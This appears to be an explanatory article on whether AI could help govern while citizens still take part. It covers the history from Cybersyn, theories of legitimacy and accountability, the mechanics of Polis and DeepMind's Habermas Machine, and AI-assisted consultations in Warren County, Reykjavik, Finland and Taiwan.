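# Could AI Help Run a National Government While Citizens Still Take Part?

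## What would it mean for an AI to take part in running a country?

Governments already use artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that infers from the data it receives how to produce predictions, text, recommendations or decisions. Much of this is office work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, has analysed 200 examples of AI in government. Its *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* reports that 45 of them concern public services and 29 concern citizen participation and open government. The examples are not a complete count, but they give an idea of where officials are trying the technology. A few governments have gone further. Albania has given an AI system a minister's title, and the United Arab Emirates has given one an advisory seat in its cabinet. A hybrid government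 is one in which an AI system has a standing role alongside elected officials, civil servants and citizens.

Whether a country should use AI to help govern depends on both feasibility, whether the system could do the work reliably for millions of people, and desirability, whether people ought to let it. An AI might be very good at dividing a transport budget even if it should not be allowed to do so. Citizens might also welcome a system that nobody knows how to build. The two questions are partly connected, because the way a system works helps determine who controls it.

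### Roles and tasks

An AI could take part in running a country with varying degrees of authority. An AI clerk has the least, and only sorts, translates and files. An adviser predicts what would happen and recommends a course of action. A mediator collects people's views and proposes statements or options they may agree on, without deciding for them. A delegate states opinions or votes on behalf of one citizen. An agent carries out a chain of actions towards a goal with little human involvement. A final decision-maker has the most authority, because its output binds people without anyone's approval.

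Government also has several tasks: setting the agenda by choosing which problems to take up, making laws, administering them, and judging disputes about them. Suppose a town is considering moving a bus route so that it passes a new hospital instead of a row of shops. An AI could do any of the following.

| Role | Setting the agenda | Making the rule | Administering | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
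| Clerk | Sorts letters about buses by topic | Formats the council's draft | Logs late buses | Files appeals |
| Adviser | Ranks complaints by urgency | Estimates the cost of each route | Suggests a timetable | Finds similar past cases |
| Mediator | Drafts a description of the problem that both sides accept | Proposes a route that shopkeepers and patients might both accept | Proposes shifts to drivers and managers | Proposes a settlement |
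| Delegate | Raises one resident's concern | Votes for one resident | Reports faults for one resident | Argues one resident's appeal |
| Agent | Starts a survey when complaints pass a limit | Drafts and circulates amendments | Reroutes buses and pays the operator | Issues refunds under fixed rules |
| Final decision-maker | Chooses what the council may discuss | Fixes the route | Sets service levels with no override | Rejects an appeal for good |

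The order is only rough. An adviser whose recommendations the council always adopts has more influence than a delegate casting one vote among twenty thousand. If every resident had a delegate, the delegates together could decide the route without any human voting on it.

A national transport budget involves the same kinds of work as the bus route. Setting the agenda might mean deciding whether parliament debates rural roads before it votes on high-speed rail. Making the law means dividing the money among regions. Administration means paying contractors, and judging might mean hearing a region's claim that the ministry broke its own formula. A clerk does much the same job in both cases, with more paperwork for the national budget. A final decision-maker has far more power over the national budget, where it determines which regions have a railway in thirty years instead of where a town puts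 a bus stop.

### From Cybersyn to the AI president

The idea of using computers to help run a country is older than today's AI. In 1962 Alexander Kharkevich, who directed a Moscow research institute, proposed a computer network to process information and control the Soviet economy. Chile later began to build a similar system. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British specialist in management cybernetics, which applies the study of control and communication to running organisations. President Salvador Allende's socialist government was taking over companies faster than it could learn to manage them. Eden Medina's *Project Cybersyn* recounts that by the end of that year the government had brought all the major mining firms and 68 of the country's most important industries into the public sector.

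Beer designed the system around the equipment Chile had. The national computer centre could spare time on one mainframe, and the telecommunications company had 400 unused telex machines (typewriters that exchange messages over a network) in storage. Factories would send production figures every day. Statistical software would estimate whether an unusual figure marked the start of a trend, a lasting jump or a blip, so that officials could attend to the plants in most trouble. Beer also planned an economic simulator for testing long-term policies, and an operations room where people would see the results and make decisions.

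The serious test came in October 1972, when truck owners began a national strike meant to halt the economy. The government used the telex network to find trucks, learn which roads were open and direct fuel and raw materials where they were needed most. Beer put the traffic at 2,000 messages a day, and Medina credits the network with helping the government survive. The machines carried messages for people, who made the decisions. The larger design was "never completely implemented", according to the publisher's summary of Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011).

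After the strike, Flores came to think that no such system could cope with runaway inflation, missing foreign credit, falling copper prices or the danger of violence. Beer drew a different lesson. He wanted to extend the system, and insisted that workers should control it and build the models of their own factories. Opposition critics called the system a new form of surveillance. The military coup of 11 September 1973, rather than a software failure, ended the project before it had operated as designed, so Cybersyn is weak evidence about whether computers can help to run a country. It does show that disputes over who controls such a system, and whom it watches, began long before the system was finished.

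Later writers extended the idea from managing factories to governing people. In 2006 A. Aneesh used the word "algocracy" for arrangements in which information technology constrains human participation in public decisions, and distinguished it from rule by bureaucracy and rule by market prices. The publisher Tim O'Reilly was more hopeful. In 2013 he argued that laws should set goals, rights and limits, while officials should keep revising detailed regulations, as programmers revise code, until they achieve the goals. In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed software delegates that would vote for individual citizens. In late 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, speculated to the podcaster Joe Rogan about an AI president of the United States. He said it could "talk to every person on Earth", learn how each of them weighs one thing against another, and optimise for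 their collective preferences.

The historian Jill Lepore, in *How We the People Lost Control of Our Lives*, quotes that remark and answers that it would be tyranny to replace elections with corporations' machines, running on rules over which the people have no say. She accepts government computing as such. In a 2026 interview for Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, she counted tabulating machines for the census and mainframes for veterans' benefits among the ordinary equipment of modern states. The "Artificial State", as she calls it, begins when people no longer consent to be governed and unelected owners govern them through machines. A publicly owned system whose rules voters could change would avoid only part of this objection. Altman describes a president that would learn what everyone wants and then act on it, but he doesn't include any way for people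 to say no.

### Participation, legitimacy and accountability

The OECD describes three levels of citizen participation in government: information, consultation and engagement. A town that publishes its new bus timetable is providing information. If it asks residents for comments and then tells them what came of those comments, it is consulting them. In engagement, residents also help set the agenda and shape the options, with the time and resources to do so, though public authorities often keep the final decision. By this standard, an interview with Altman's president would fall short of consultation, however thorough it was, if the AI never told citizens what came of their answers.

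In OECD survey data, 69% of people who feel they have a say report high trust in government, against 22% of those who feel they don't. This is a correlation, and trusting government may also make people feel they have a say.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. In the normative sense, it is the right to govern. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, it is people's belief that a government has that right. An opinion poll can measure this belief but can't establish the right, because people might like an AI minister that has no right to its powers, or dislike a properly elected council that has every right to its own.

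The right to govern is distinct from good results, fair procedures and citizen input, though these may help give rise to it. Suppose the new bus route gets patients to the hospital in half the time, and the planners applied the same criteria to every neighbourhood and read every comment. A resident could grant all of this and still ask who authorised the planners to move the bus. A council with full authority can also vote for a bad route. Philosophers have allowed for both cases. For Philip Pettit, a state that imposes a just social order in the wrong way is illegitimate, while John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate and yet unjust.

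Philosophers disagree about what gives a government the right to rule. Some think it comes from the will of the citizens, through their consent, their participation or reasons they could all accept. Jeremy Bentham thought it depends on consequences, and judged a law by whether it adds to the citizens' happiness. Others, in a tradition with roots in Plato, think those who know best should rule. Which view is right matters a great deal for an AI, because it might produce good results or have the relevant knowledge without anyone having agreed to its rule.

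Accountability is narrower than either of these ideas. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The standard example is a transport minister appearing before a parliamentary committee. Publishing the budget model's source code would make the model transparent, but Bovens does not count transparency alone as accountability, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. Consultation does not count either, because it takes place before the decision and accountability comes afterwards.

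Bovens had people and organisations in mind as actors, so when a ministry's software makes a decision, the natural actor is the ministry. But he counts a forum's power to block or amend a decision among the possible consequences. In that limited sense, a parliament could hold a budget system in check by overruling it, even though nobody can dismiss or shame software.

### The scaling claim

Hopes for hybrid government often rest on the scaling claim, which holds that a system that works for a street or a town could be enlarged step by step to a nation. One example is deliberation, the exchange of reasons before a collective decision, which has traditionally worked only in small groups. Yuval Rymon (2025), in *Of the People, By the Algorithm*, a literature review by a master's student, reports the political theorist Hélène Landemore's suggestion that AI could let hundreds of thousands of people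 deliberate online.

The argument has the structure of a proof by induction. Its premises are that the system works at some small size and that, whenever it works at one size, it can be made to work at twice that size. Thirteen doublings take a town of 10,000 people past 80 million, so if both premises hold, the system can be made to work for a nation. But the second premise has to hold at every step, and small losses compound. If each doubling lost 5% of whatever made the system good, few people would notice the loss at any one step, but only about half of the original quality would remain at the end.

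A system can also grow in both reach and authority. A mediator that expands from one town to a whole country reaches more people but still decides nothing. A system that starts by mediating over a bus route and ends up setting the transport budget serves more people and also has more authority. Success in reaching more people is not evidence that a system would succeed with more authority.

Forty neighbours form 780 pairs, and they could all hear one another out in an evening. Ten thousand residents form nearly 50 million pairs, and a country of 50 million people forms about 1.25 quadrillion. Long before a group reaches that size, summaries have to replace most of the conversation. On Rymon's account, Landemore offers a practical approximation of a discussion among everyone. The scaling claim assumes this approximation is good enough that a reason given by only a few people can still reach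 and persuade the rest.

The stakes are higher for a country than for a town. A town that dislikes its new bus route can restore the old one next month, but nobody can undo a half-built railway that quickly. A national budget also gives companies, parties and foreign governments far more reason to manipulate the system. Relying on the scaling claim means assuming that safeguards can grow as fast as the harm from an error and the reward for cheating.

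Residents know their own street well enough to tell at once when a summary of its problems is wrong, but no one has that first-hand knowledge of a whole country's transport. An AI system would have to gather information that individuals cannot see, and if it also made decisions, it would need a goal. Rymon, drawing on the political scientists Pascal König and Georg Wenzelburger, argues that automated decisions work only with stable, unambiguous goals that have clear measures of success, and with cases that recur often enough to learn from. Keeping buses on time meets both conditions well. Extending automated decisions to the budget assumes that the choice between safer roads in one region and faster trains in another can be made to meet them too.

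The last assumption is consent. Someone who dislikes the town's system can complain to a councillor in the street or move ten miles away. Leaving a country is much harder, so staying is poor evidence of agreement. David Hume made a similar point against John Locke's theory that government rests on consent. He objected that states have almost always arisen from violence and that getting everyone's consent is not feasible. An AI with a national role would face the same difficulty. The country would have to find a way to obtain and renew its citizens' agreement, or base the AI's right to its role on something other than consent.

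## How does an AI mediator help a group find agreement?

An AI mediator can look for agreement in people's votes or in their written opinions. On Polis, an open-source website from 2012, people vote on one another's short statements, and software finds the statements that opposing camps both accept. The Habermas Machine, an experimental system from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, drafts a joint statement for a group from its members' written opinions. It relies on large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce new text.

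### How Polis turns votes into a map

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which an organiser asks an open question, such as how a town's buses should change, and usually adds a few statements for the first visitors to vote on. Participants answer each statement with agree, disagree or pass, and can submit their own. They can't reply to one another, because the designers wanted to stop individuals from dragging a conversation off topic.

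Polis stores the votes in a table called the vote matrix, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree vote is +1, a disagree vote is −1 and a pass is 0. Most people vote on only some of the statements, which leaves gaps. Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, and drops anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements.

A table with a hundred columns is hard to picture, so Polis uses principal components analysis, a standard statistical method, to reduce it to a flat map. The analysis first finds the mixture of statements on which participants differ most. If people who want a hospital bus also tend to want cheaper fares and fewer parking spaces, those three statements will weigh heavily in the same mixture. It then finds a second mixture, unrelated to the first, that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible. Each participant's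 scores on the two mixtures set their position on the map, so people who voted alike appear close together.

Filling in missing votes with averages pulls people who cast few votes towards the centre. To correct for this, Polis multiplies each person's position by the square root of the total number of statements divided by the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre as they were before the correction. Small and colleagues call this correction "somewhat ad hoc".

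Polis then sorts the participants into opinion groups using a method called k-means clustering. The method places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the middle of its members. It repeats the assigning and moving until the groups stop changing. Polis tries two, three, four and five groups, and keeps the number that makes people most similar to their own group and most different from the others.

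The map can leave out most of the variation in votes. In a 2015 Taiwanese conversation about the taxi company Uber, the first mixture captured 22% of that variation and the second 6.2%, so the map left out more than 70%. Two people in the same opinion group may therefore still disagree about many things.

### The score for agreement across groups

Once it has the groups, Polis estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with each statement:

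(1 + agree votes in the group) ÷ (2 + all votes in the group)

The extra 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half before anyone has voted. If the only vote so far is an agree, the estimate is two thirds rather than one, so a single vote doesn't look like unanimity. Polis then multiplies all the groups' estimates together, and Small and colleagues call the result group-aware consensus.

Suppose 120 residents vote on the bus route, and the clustering splits them into group A, with 100 people, mostly patients, and group B, with 20 people, mostly shopkeepers. Statement X is "Every bus should go past the hospital", and statement Y is "Every second bus should go past the hospital".

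| | Agree in group A | Agree in group B | Total agree votes | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Score across groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 90 of 100 | 2 of 20 | 92 | 91/102 = 0.89 | 3/22 = 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Statement Y | 65 of 100 | 13 of 20 | 78 | 66/102 = 0.65 | 14/22 = 0.64 | 0.41 |

X would win an ordinary vote by 92 to 78, but Y's score is more than three times as high because one very low number drags down the whole product. If one more shopkeeper agreed with X instead of rejecting it, X's score would rise by a third, while one more patient agreeing would raise it by about 1%.

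The same estimates can be used to find the statements that set a group apart. Patients are about 6.5 times as likely as shopkeepers to agree with X, so X is a good description of what makes patients distinctive. The two groups are almost equally likely to agree with Y, so Y doesn't distinguish them.

Giving a group of 20 the same weight as a group of 100 is a political choice, though the formula makes it look technical. It protects a minority from being outvoted, but it also gives any bloc of voters identified by the clustering something close to a veto. It does nothing for people who share a grievance but are too scattered on the map to form a group.

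Polis influences the outcome in another way, by choosing which statement each person sees next. The choice is random, but some statements have better odds. The weight of a statement is

[agree × (1 − pass) × (1 + extremity) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

where "agree" and "pass" are the estimated chances of those votes among all participants, "extremity" measures how much the statement helps to place people on the map, and N is the number of votes it has received. The last term gives new statements a chance to be seen. It starts at 9, falls to 2 after fifteen votes and then approaches 1. Even so, people who vote early and never return miss everything that others submit later. Moderators can also remove statements, and Small and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on their goodwill.

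None of this involves the meaning of the statements, so the software would work just as well in Chinese, or on pictures. Janet Connor, an anthropologist, thinks this is the source of the problem. In *Computing consensus* (2026), she quotes Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small Dutch city. His group gave up Polis after one try. Polis had reported consensus among statements with "no substantive connections" between them, and he doubted that consensus was the right word.

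We can't tell from one association's experience how often this happens, but his description of the output is accurate. Polis finds separate statements that each group tends to accept. Everyone might agree that fares should fall and that buses should run more often, and both statements would score well even if the town could afford only one. A council can use Polis to see where to look for a compromise, but somebody still has to write it.

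### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

The Habermas Machine does that writing. It imitates a caucus mediator, who meets each side of a dispute in private and then proposes something they might all accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues published its original test in the journal Science in October 2024, as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

A group, usually of five people, receives a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member has five minutes to write an opinion in private, normally with reasons. These opinions averaged 65 words. One language model, the generative model, then drafts many possible group statements from the opinions. A second model, the reward model, takes each person's opinion and predicts how much that person would agree with each draft. The system uses these predictions to rank the drafts for each member,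 then combines the rankings in a simulated election.

The members then rank the few drafts shortlisted by the simulated election. Each member writes a critique of the winning statement, again in private. The system uses the opinions, the critiques and the first winner to write revised statements, which the members also rank. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the winning revision. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

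Both models began as copies of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model, and trained on earlier rounds of the same exercise. The generative model learned from statements that participants had rated highly, and the reward model learned from participants' rankings. In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that the simulated election, which is missing when a language model writes only one summary, contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed.

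### The Schulze method

The simulated election needs a rule for turning several rankings into one winner. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which takes its name from its inventor, Markus Schulze. Its purpose is easiest to see in a case where majorities go round in a circle. Suppose seven people rank three draft statements, R, S and T, from best to worst:

- Three people rank them R, S, T.
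- Two people rank them S, T, R.
- Two people rank them T, R, S.

Five of seven people prefer draft R to draft S, and five prefer S to draft T, but four prefer T to R. Whichever draft wins, a majority would have preferred another.

The Schulze method compares every pair of drafts and then looks at chains of victories, each as strong as its weakest victory. R beats S directly with five votes. S beats T with five votes and T beats R with four, so the chain from S to R has a strength of only four, and R ranks above S. R also ranks above T, because the chain from R through S to T has a strength of five, while T beats R with only four votes. R therefore wins, and the method in effect sets aside T's victory over R, the narrowest of the three majorities.

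The Schulze method also handles near-identical drafts well, which matters when a program can write dozens of them. If people could vote for only one favourite, four supporters of a compromise might split evenly between two wordings of it, and a rival draft with three votes would win. Under the Schulze method, adding the second wording can't make the rival win.

An earlier version of the system predicted how strongly each person would agree with a draft and combined those predictions into a total. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues explain that this assumes one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's, and that people could gain by exaggerating. Rankings avoid both problems, but they don't record how strongly people feel, so a shopkeeper who would lose her business counts the same as a resident with a mild preference.

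The election is also only as fair as the predictions it uses. If the reward model wrongly predicts the preferences of people who write in a dialect or struggle to put their views into words, the election in effect counts the wrong votes for them. The developers suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings.

### What the experiment found

The experiment involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom in total, most of them recruited through an online research platform. In one part, Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators. They formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus if the group preferred their statements. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, without knowing any more about the issue than their own group had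 written.

Participants preferred the AI mediator's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 people judged the AI's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

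The AI mediator's lead was modest. The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training, and they couldn't revise their statements after criticism, so the result doesn't show that the AI would do better than a professional mediator. Its speed advantage is much clearer, since it wrote statements in seconds while people took several minutes.

Participants' critiques improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement to the original in 64% to 68% of cases. To check whether this was only because they had put work into the revision, the researchers ran another 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the revised statements came from a version of the system that never received the critiques. The groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

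The groups also became less divided. The researchers subtracted the smaller camp's share of the group from the larger camp's, so a higher score means less division. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20 percentage points (60% minus 40%), and one that splits four to one scores 60, so one person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points. The average score rose by about eight points after people used the machine, which is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that reached unanimity rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

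In 60% of rounds, people said their view had not changed, and in 30% they said it had moved closer to the group's.

To test whether people converged merely because they had learned what others thought, the researchers ran 75 groups in which members read and rated one another's written opinions but saw no group statement. They found no change in division. However, they never compared the machine with a live discussion, which is very different from reading five paragraphs, so their results don't show whether the machine reduces division more than a conversation would. In the rounds where human mediators' statements beat the machine's, opinions converged in a similar way, which suggests that a good compromise text has this effect whoever writes it.

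### What happened to minorities

To see whose views ended up in the group statements, the researchers used a program that converts text into 768 numbers, which serve as coordinates for a point in space. For each question, they drew a line from the "disagree" side to the "agree" side and measured where each opinion and group statement fell along it. They used these positions to estimate how much weight a statement gave to the minority.

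On average, the minority made up 29% of a group. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, almost exactly in proportion to its size, and 0.36 in the statements revised after the critiques. The weight probably rose because the first statement pleased the majority, so the minority had more to criticize, and the revision incorporated those criticisms.

The measurement is rough, since a text's position on the line accounted for only about 41% of the variation in how people had rated their own stance. A larger share of the text also didn't win a position more supporters. Support for the majority's position grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and support for the minority's grew in 20% to 26%.

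### The virtual citizens' assembly

People who sign up to an online research platform may not resemble the country. For the last part of the experiment, the Sortition Foundation, which recruits members for citizens' assemblies, selected a group of 200 people that matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions. Endorsement of the statements was about as high as in the earlier parts of the experiment, and division fell by a similar amount.

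Separate groups often moved in the same direction. Agreement that Britain should try to reduce its prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change. The asylum shift turned a minority position into a narrow majority, so it matters whether bias in the machine's statements caused it. The researchers tested whether groups shifted more when the statements leaned further towards one side and found no significant link, but with so few groups, the test could easily have missed a small bias.

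Citizens' assemblies normally hear from experts and examine evidence, but this one did not. The Habermas Machine does not check facts, so if all five members of a group believe that the hospital is about to close, its statement may include that claim, whether or not it is true.

### Later tests

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) tested an AI facilitator in live online chats between three people who had to divide money among charities. On average, participants rated how heard they felt at 4.5 without the facilitator and 4.4 with either of two versions of it. Their average satisfaction was 4.5 in all three cases. This facilitator guides a chat and doesn't write a joint statement, so the result doesn't affect the 2024 findings. But it suggests that adding an AI to a small group that already talks easily may not improve the experience.

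AI mediation may also discourage people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if an AI facilitated it. The reluctance was strongest among those already sceptical of AI. Participants judged the idea without seeing what such a system produces, so some might change their minds after trying it. But an assembly that sceptics refuse to join can't represent them, even if the mediation is fair to those who attend.

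### Is this deliberation?

Nicolás Palomo Hernández, a political theorist, doubts that users of the Habermas Machine really exchange reasons, as deliberation requires. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), he points out that they act only four times, twice to write and twice to evaluate, and always alone. They never have to defend an opinion to anyone who disagrees. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, argues more bluntly that finding consensus automatically, without human interaction, can't reasonably be called deliberation.

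Suppose a shopkeeper writes that she will go out of business within a year if the bus moves. In a meeting, a patient could ask how she knows, and she might produce her accounts or admit that she was guessing. With the Habermas Machine, the patient never sees what she wrote. He sees a group statement, which may not mention her shop, and he can criticise the statement but can't question her. Each of them learns the other's reasons only if the software includes them, and only in the software's words.

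In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues accept part of this. They agree that private mediation loses much of the trust, empathy and reciprocity that people can build face to face, but people may speak more honestly when nobody is there to judge them. The developers think no experiment has yet settled whether personal contact is necessary for a good proposal, or for people to stand by it later. They add that most citizens never get a seat at a face-to-face assembly, so the comparison should include everyone left out. In surveys during the original experiment, participants mostly felt that they had influenced the result, and almost never felt pressure to adopt a view.

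These are reasonable points, but they defend the machine more as a useful form of consultation than as deliberation. People can also feel that they had influence without anyone having answered their reasons. The developers are open to letting participants talk to each other, and suggest that a human facilitator could use the machine to draft statements and then edit them. This would leave room for the patient to question the shopkeeper before anyone votes.

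Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* also objects that the designers built the system to bring people together and then treated convergence as proof that it had worked. This is partly unfair. Training rewarded the system for statements that people endorsed, and the researchers measured changes of opinion separately. But the criticism is right about endorsement, because the system's success at what it was trained to do can't show that the training had the right goal. People might endorse a statement because it is vague. Every resident could support "a bus service that meets the needs of the whole community" without helping the council choose a route. Drawing on such criticism, *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) proposes that participants should also be able to trace, contest and change how a system represents their contributions.

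Palomo Hernández goes further and argues that the machine fails unless the discussion ends in agreement. He thinks its developers have misread Habermas, who held that people should enter a discussion open to agreement but may properly leave without it. The developers reply that common ground can include a clear account of a dispute. A group might agree that the hospital needs a bus but disagree about whether the shops should lose theirs, and a statement that said so would give the council something precise to vote on. The design allows such a statement, but it would have to outrank smoother drafts that hide the disagreement, because the reward model predicts which draft people will like.

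Participants' answers in the experiment did not affect any law or bus route, so they had little reason to misrepresent their views. Tessler and colleagues leave open whether people would take part in good faith if the stakes were real, and warn that regular users might learn to manipulate the result. For example, the shopkeeper could write that she opposes every change to the route, even if she would accept half the buses, hoping that the reward model would then rank that compromise last for her and favour a draft that leaves the route alone.

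## What have public consultations run with these tools achieved?

In February 2025 the government of Warren County, Kentucky, asked the public what it wanted to see over the next 25 years, and used AI to help sort the replies. Unlike the people who tried the Habermas Machine, the county's residents had a stake in their answers. The county grew by 11% between 2020 and 2025, to about 150,000 people. Its *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) gives a projection of 233,000 for 2050, an increase roughly equal to the population of Bowling Green, the county's main city.

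### Bowling Green

The county worked with InnoEngine, a local strategy firm, and Jigsaw, a part of Google that builds tools for online discussion. For 33 days, they used a website to ask one open question of anyone who lived, worked or spent time in the county, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*. Participants used Polis to post ideas and vote on other people's. The official results, *We Asked. You answered*, count 7,890 participants and 1,034,868 votes. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* counts 3,940 ideas and calls the exercise the largest town hall in United States history. The comparison is loose because Polis, unlike a town hall, doesn't let participants reply to one another.

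The turnout was 5.3% of the county's population, or about one person in 19. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* advertises it as equivalent to one in ten Bowling Green residents, but that figure divides participants from the whole county by the population of the city alone. The site collected no personal information, so nobody can say how many participants lived somewhere else.

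Even at 5.3%, turnout was far above normal. Doug Gorman, the county's elected head, said in County News' *AI-powered town hall gives thousands a voice in county planning* that fewer than 200 people usually attend the county's public meetings. The Warren County Clerk's *Cumulative Results Report* (2024) records 57,435 ballots in the November 2024 election, so about one person joined the consultation for every seven who voted.

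Volunteers looked for participants in soup kitchens, flea markets, international grocery stores and the queue for driving licences, whereas a citizens' assembly would have chosen them by lot. County News reports that the volunteers reached Burmese refugees and Afghan Uber drivers. Libraries lent iPads in areas with less access to technology. This probably widened the mix of participants, but nobody can check because the site stored no demographic data.

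A large turnout doesn't solve this problem. Suppose 40% of the county wants a new park, and those people are twice as likely as everyone else to take part. Then about 57% of participants will want the park, whether 800 people vote or 80,000.

The bias would have to be much bigger to explain the county's clearest result. In Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?*, Gorman said that over 80% of the feedback on redeveloping the riverfront was positive. If the county were evenly divided, supporters would have to be four times as likely as opponents to vote on the idea to produce that figure. That is possible but not very likely, so most of the county probably likes the idea. But a fairly ordinary difference in turnout could explain the lead of a proposal that won 55% or 60% of the votes.

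After voting closed, a Jigsaw program called Sensemaker, which runs on Google's Gemini language model, sorted the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics and drafted summaries. For example, entertainment venues drew 330 ideas, and roads and traffic drew 209. Google Cloud, which has an interest in promoting the software, claims that it saved 28 days of work on average. The official results include a warning to verify the AI's conclusions before using them to make decisions.

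### From a million votes to nine initiatives

After that, people did most of the work. Volunteers had formed eight groups on subjects such as housing, public health and tourism. They read the public's ideas, combined them with their own analysis and wrote recommendations. InnoEngine and a steering committee merged these into nine priority initiatives, which they presented to the Fiscal Court, the county's governing body, on 30 April 2026. The county had asked for recommendations but had not promised to follow them.

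Some of the initiatives are close to what residents asked for, such as more entertainment venues and a developed riverfront. Others aim to attract company founders or tell a consistent story about the region. None comes with vote counts, so residents can't tell from the plan how much of it came from the public and how much from the volunteers. For example, the official results list traffic on Scottsville Road among the things people raised a lot. The initiative on land use and infrastructure proposes shuttles for workers, connected greenways and more ways to travel without a car, but it never mentions that road. One congested street may not belong in a 25-year vision, but the people who complained about it have no way to find out what happened to their complaint.

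The riverfront project is the best evidence that a consultation influenced a government's plans. The county had already held many planning sessions about the riverfront before the consultation. Gorman told County News that planning was now moving "full steam ahead", and that the county was exploring an outdoor amphitheatre because of the feedback. The public therefore backed a project the county already favoured, and may have added an amphitheatre to it.

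Warren County is now drafting its comprehensive plan, which is a harder test because the plan will include a land use policy, by which particular landowners and neighbourhoods can gain or lose. It is much harder to agree on whose farmland should become housing than on a nicer riverfront. According to the Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026), staff and InnoEngine have re-sorted the million votes to fit the plan's categories and are drafting its goals with the volunteer groups. The commission scheduled face-to-face meetings and surveys for August to December 2026, and expects to finish the plan by the end of 2027.

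MIT Technology Review's *A small US city experiments with AI* (2025) argued that the real test would be whether the government acted on the results. Eighteen months after the vote, the county has taken the results seriously and kept using them, but most of the decisions are still to come.

### Reykjavik and Finland

Reykjavik, with about 140,000 people, has a much longer record. *People Decide* (2024), by Citizens Foundation, the non-profit that built the Better Reykjavik website, traces the city's consultations to the collapse of public trust after Iceland's 2008 banking crisis. Residents propose ideas, argue for and against them, and rank them. The city uses the results to set its agenda and fund neighbourhood improvements. The foundation reports that tens of thousands of residents have taken part and that the city has carried out hundreds of their ideas.

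These totals come from the platform's maker and cover about fifteen years, so they can't be compared with one month in Kentucky. They also don't show how many ideas failed. But a finished playground is better evidence of uptake (what a government does with a consultation's results) than a paragraph in a vision document.

Better Reykjavik started without AI, as the foundation acknowledges. Its success suggests that an established routine, with money set aside for small projects, may matter more than sophisticated software. The foundation later added AI in other places. In New Jersey in 2024, more than 2,200 workers ranked their concerns about generative AI. AI agents then researched the causes and drafted policy options for people to review.

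In 2024, the Finnish innovation fund Sitra used Polis for a national consultation. According to the OECD, over 18,000 people voted on statements about a range of policies. That is more than twice the number who took part in Warren County, but only 0.3% of Finland's population of about 5.6 million.

### vTaiwan and the 80% claim

vTaiwan is the most famous of these projects. It began in 2015 as a joint effort of Taiwan's government and civic volunteers, among them the programmer Audrey Tang, who later became digital minister. It used Polis for the conversation about Uber described earlier.

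In 2016 about 450 people joined vTaiwan's consultation on online sales of alcohol, or about 0.002% of Taiwan's roughly 23 million people. Taiwan would have needed about 1.2 million participants to match Warren County's share.

The comparison is a little unfair to vTaiwan, because nearly everyone in a county has an opinion about what it should build, whereas few people care how a website checks the age of someone buying alcohol. The 450 participants chose to join, so their agreement can point to a workable rule but doesn't show what the Taiwanese public wants. A random sample of that size would have estimated national opinion to within about five percentage points.

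Admirers of vTaiwan often say that it has dealt with 26 national issues and that more than 80% of them led to government action. For example, Nathan Gardels's *A New Governing Ecosystem Is Evolving*, published in Noema magazine, makes this claim but gives no source for the figures and doesn't define "action". The figures imply that the government acted on at least 21 issues. That could mean 21 new laws, but it could also include draft bills that never reached a vote, new guidance from a ministry or promises to study an issue.

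Even 21 laws would not show that the participants had influenced the government. If a platform mainly takes up questions that a ministry already wants to settle, most of its consultations will end in action whatever people say. Measuring influence would require comparing what each ministry did with what it had intended beforehand. The riverfront in Bowling Green would count as a success by the 80% standard, although the county was planning to redevelop it anyway.

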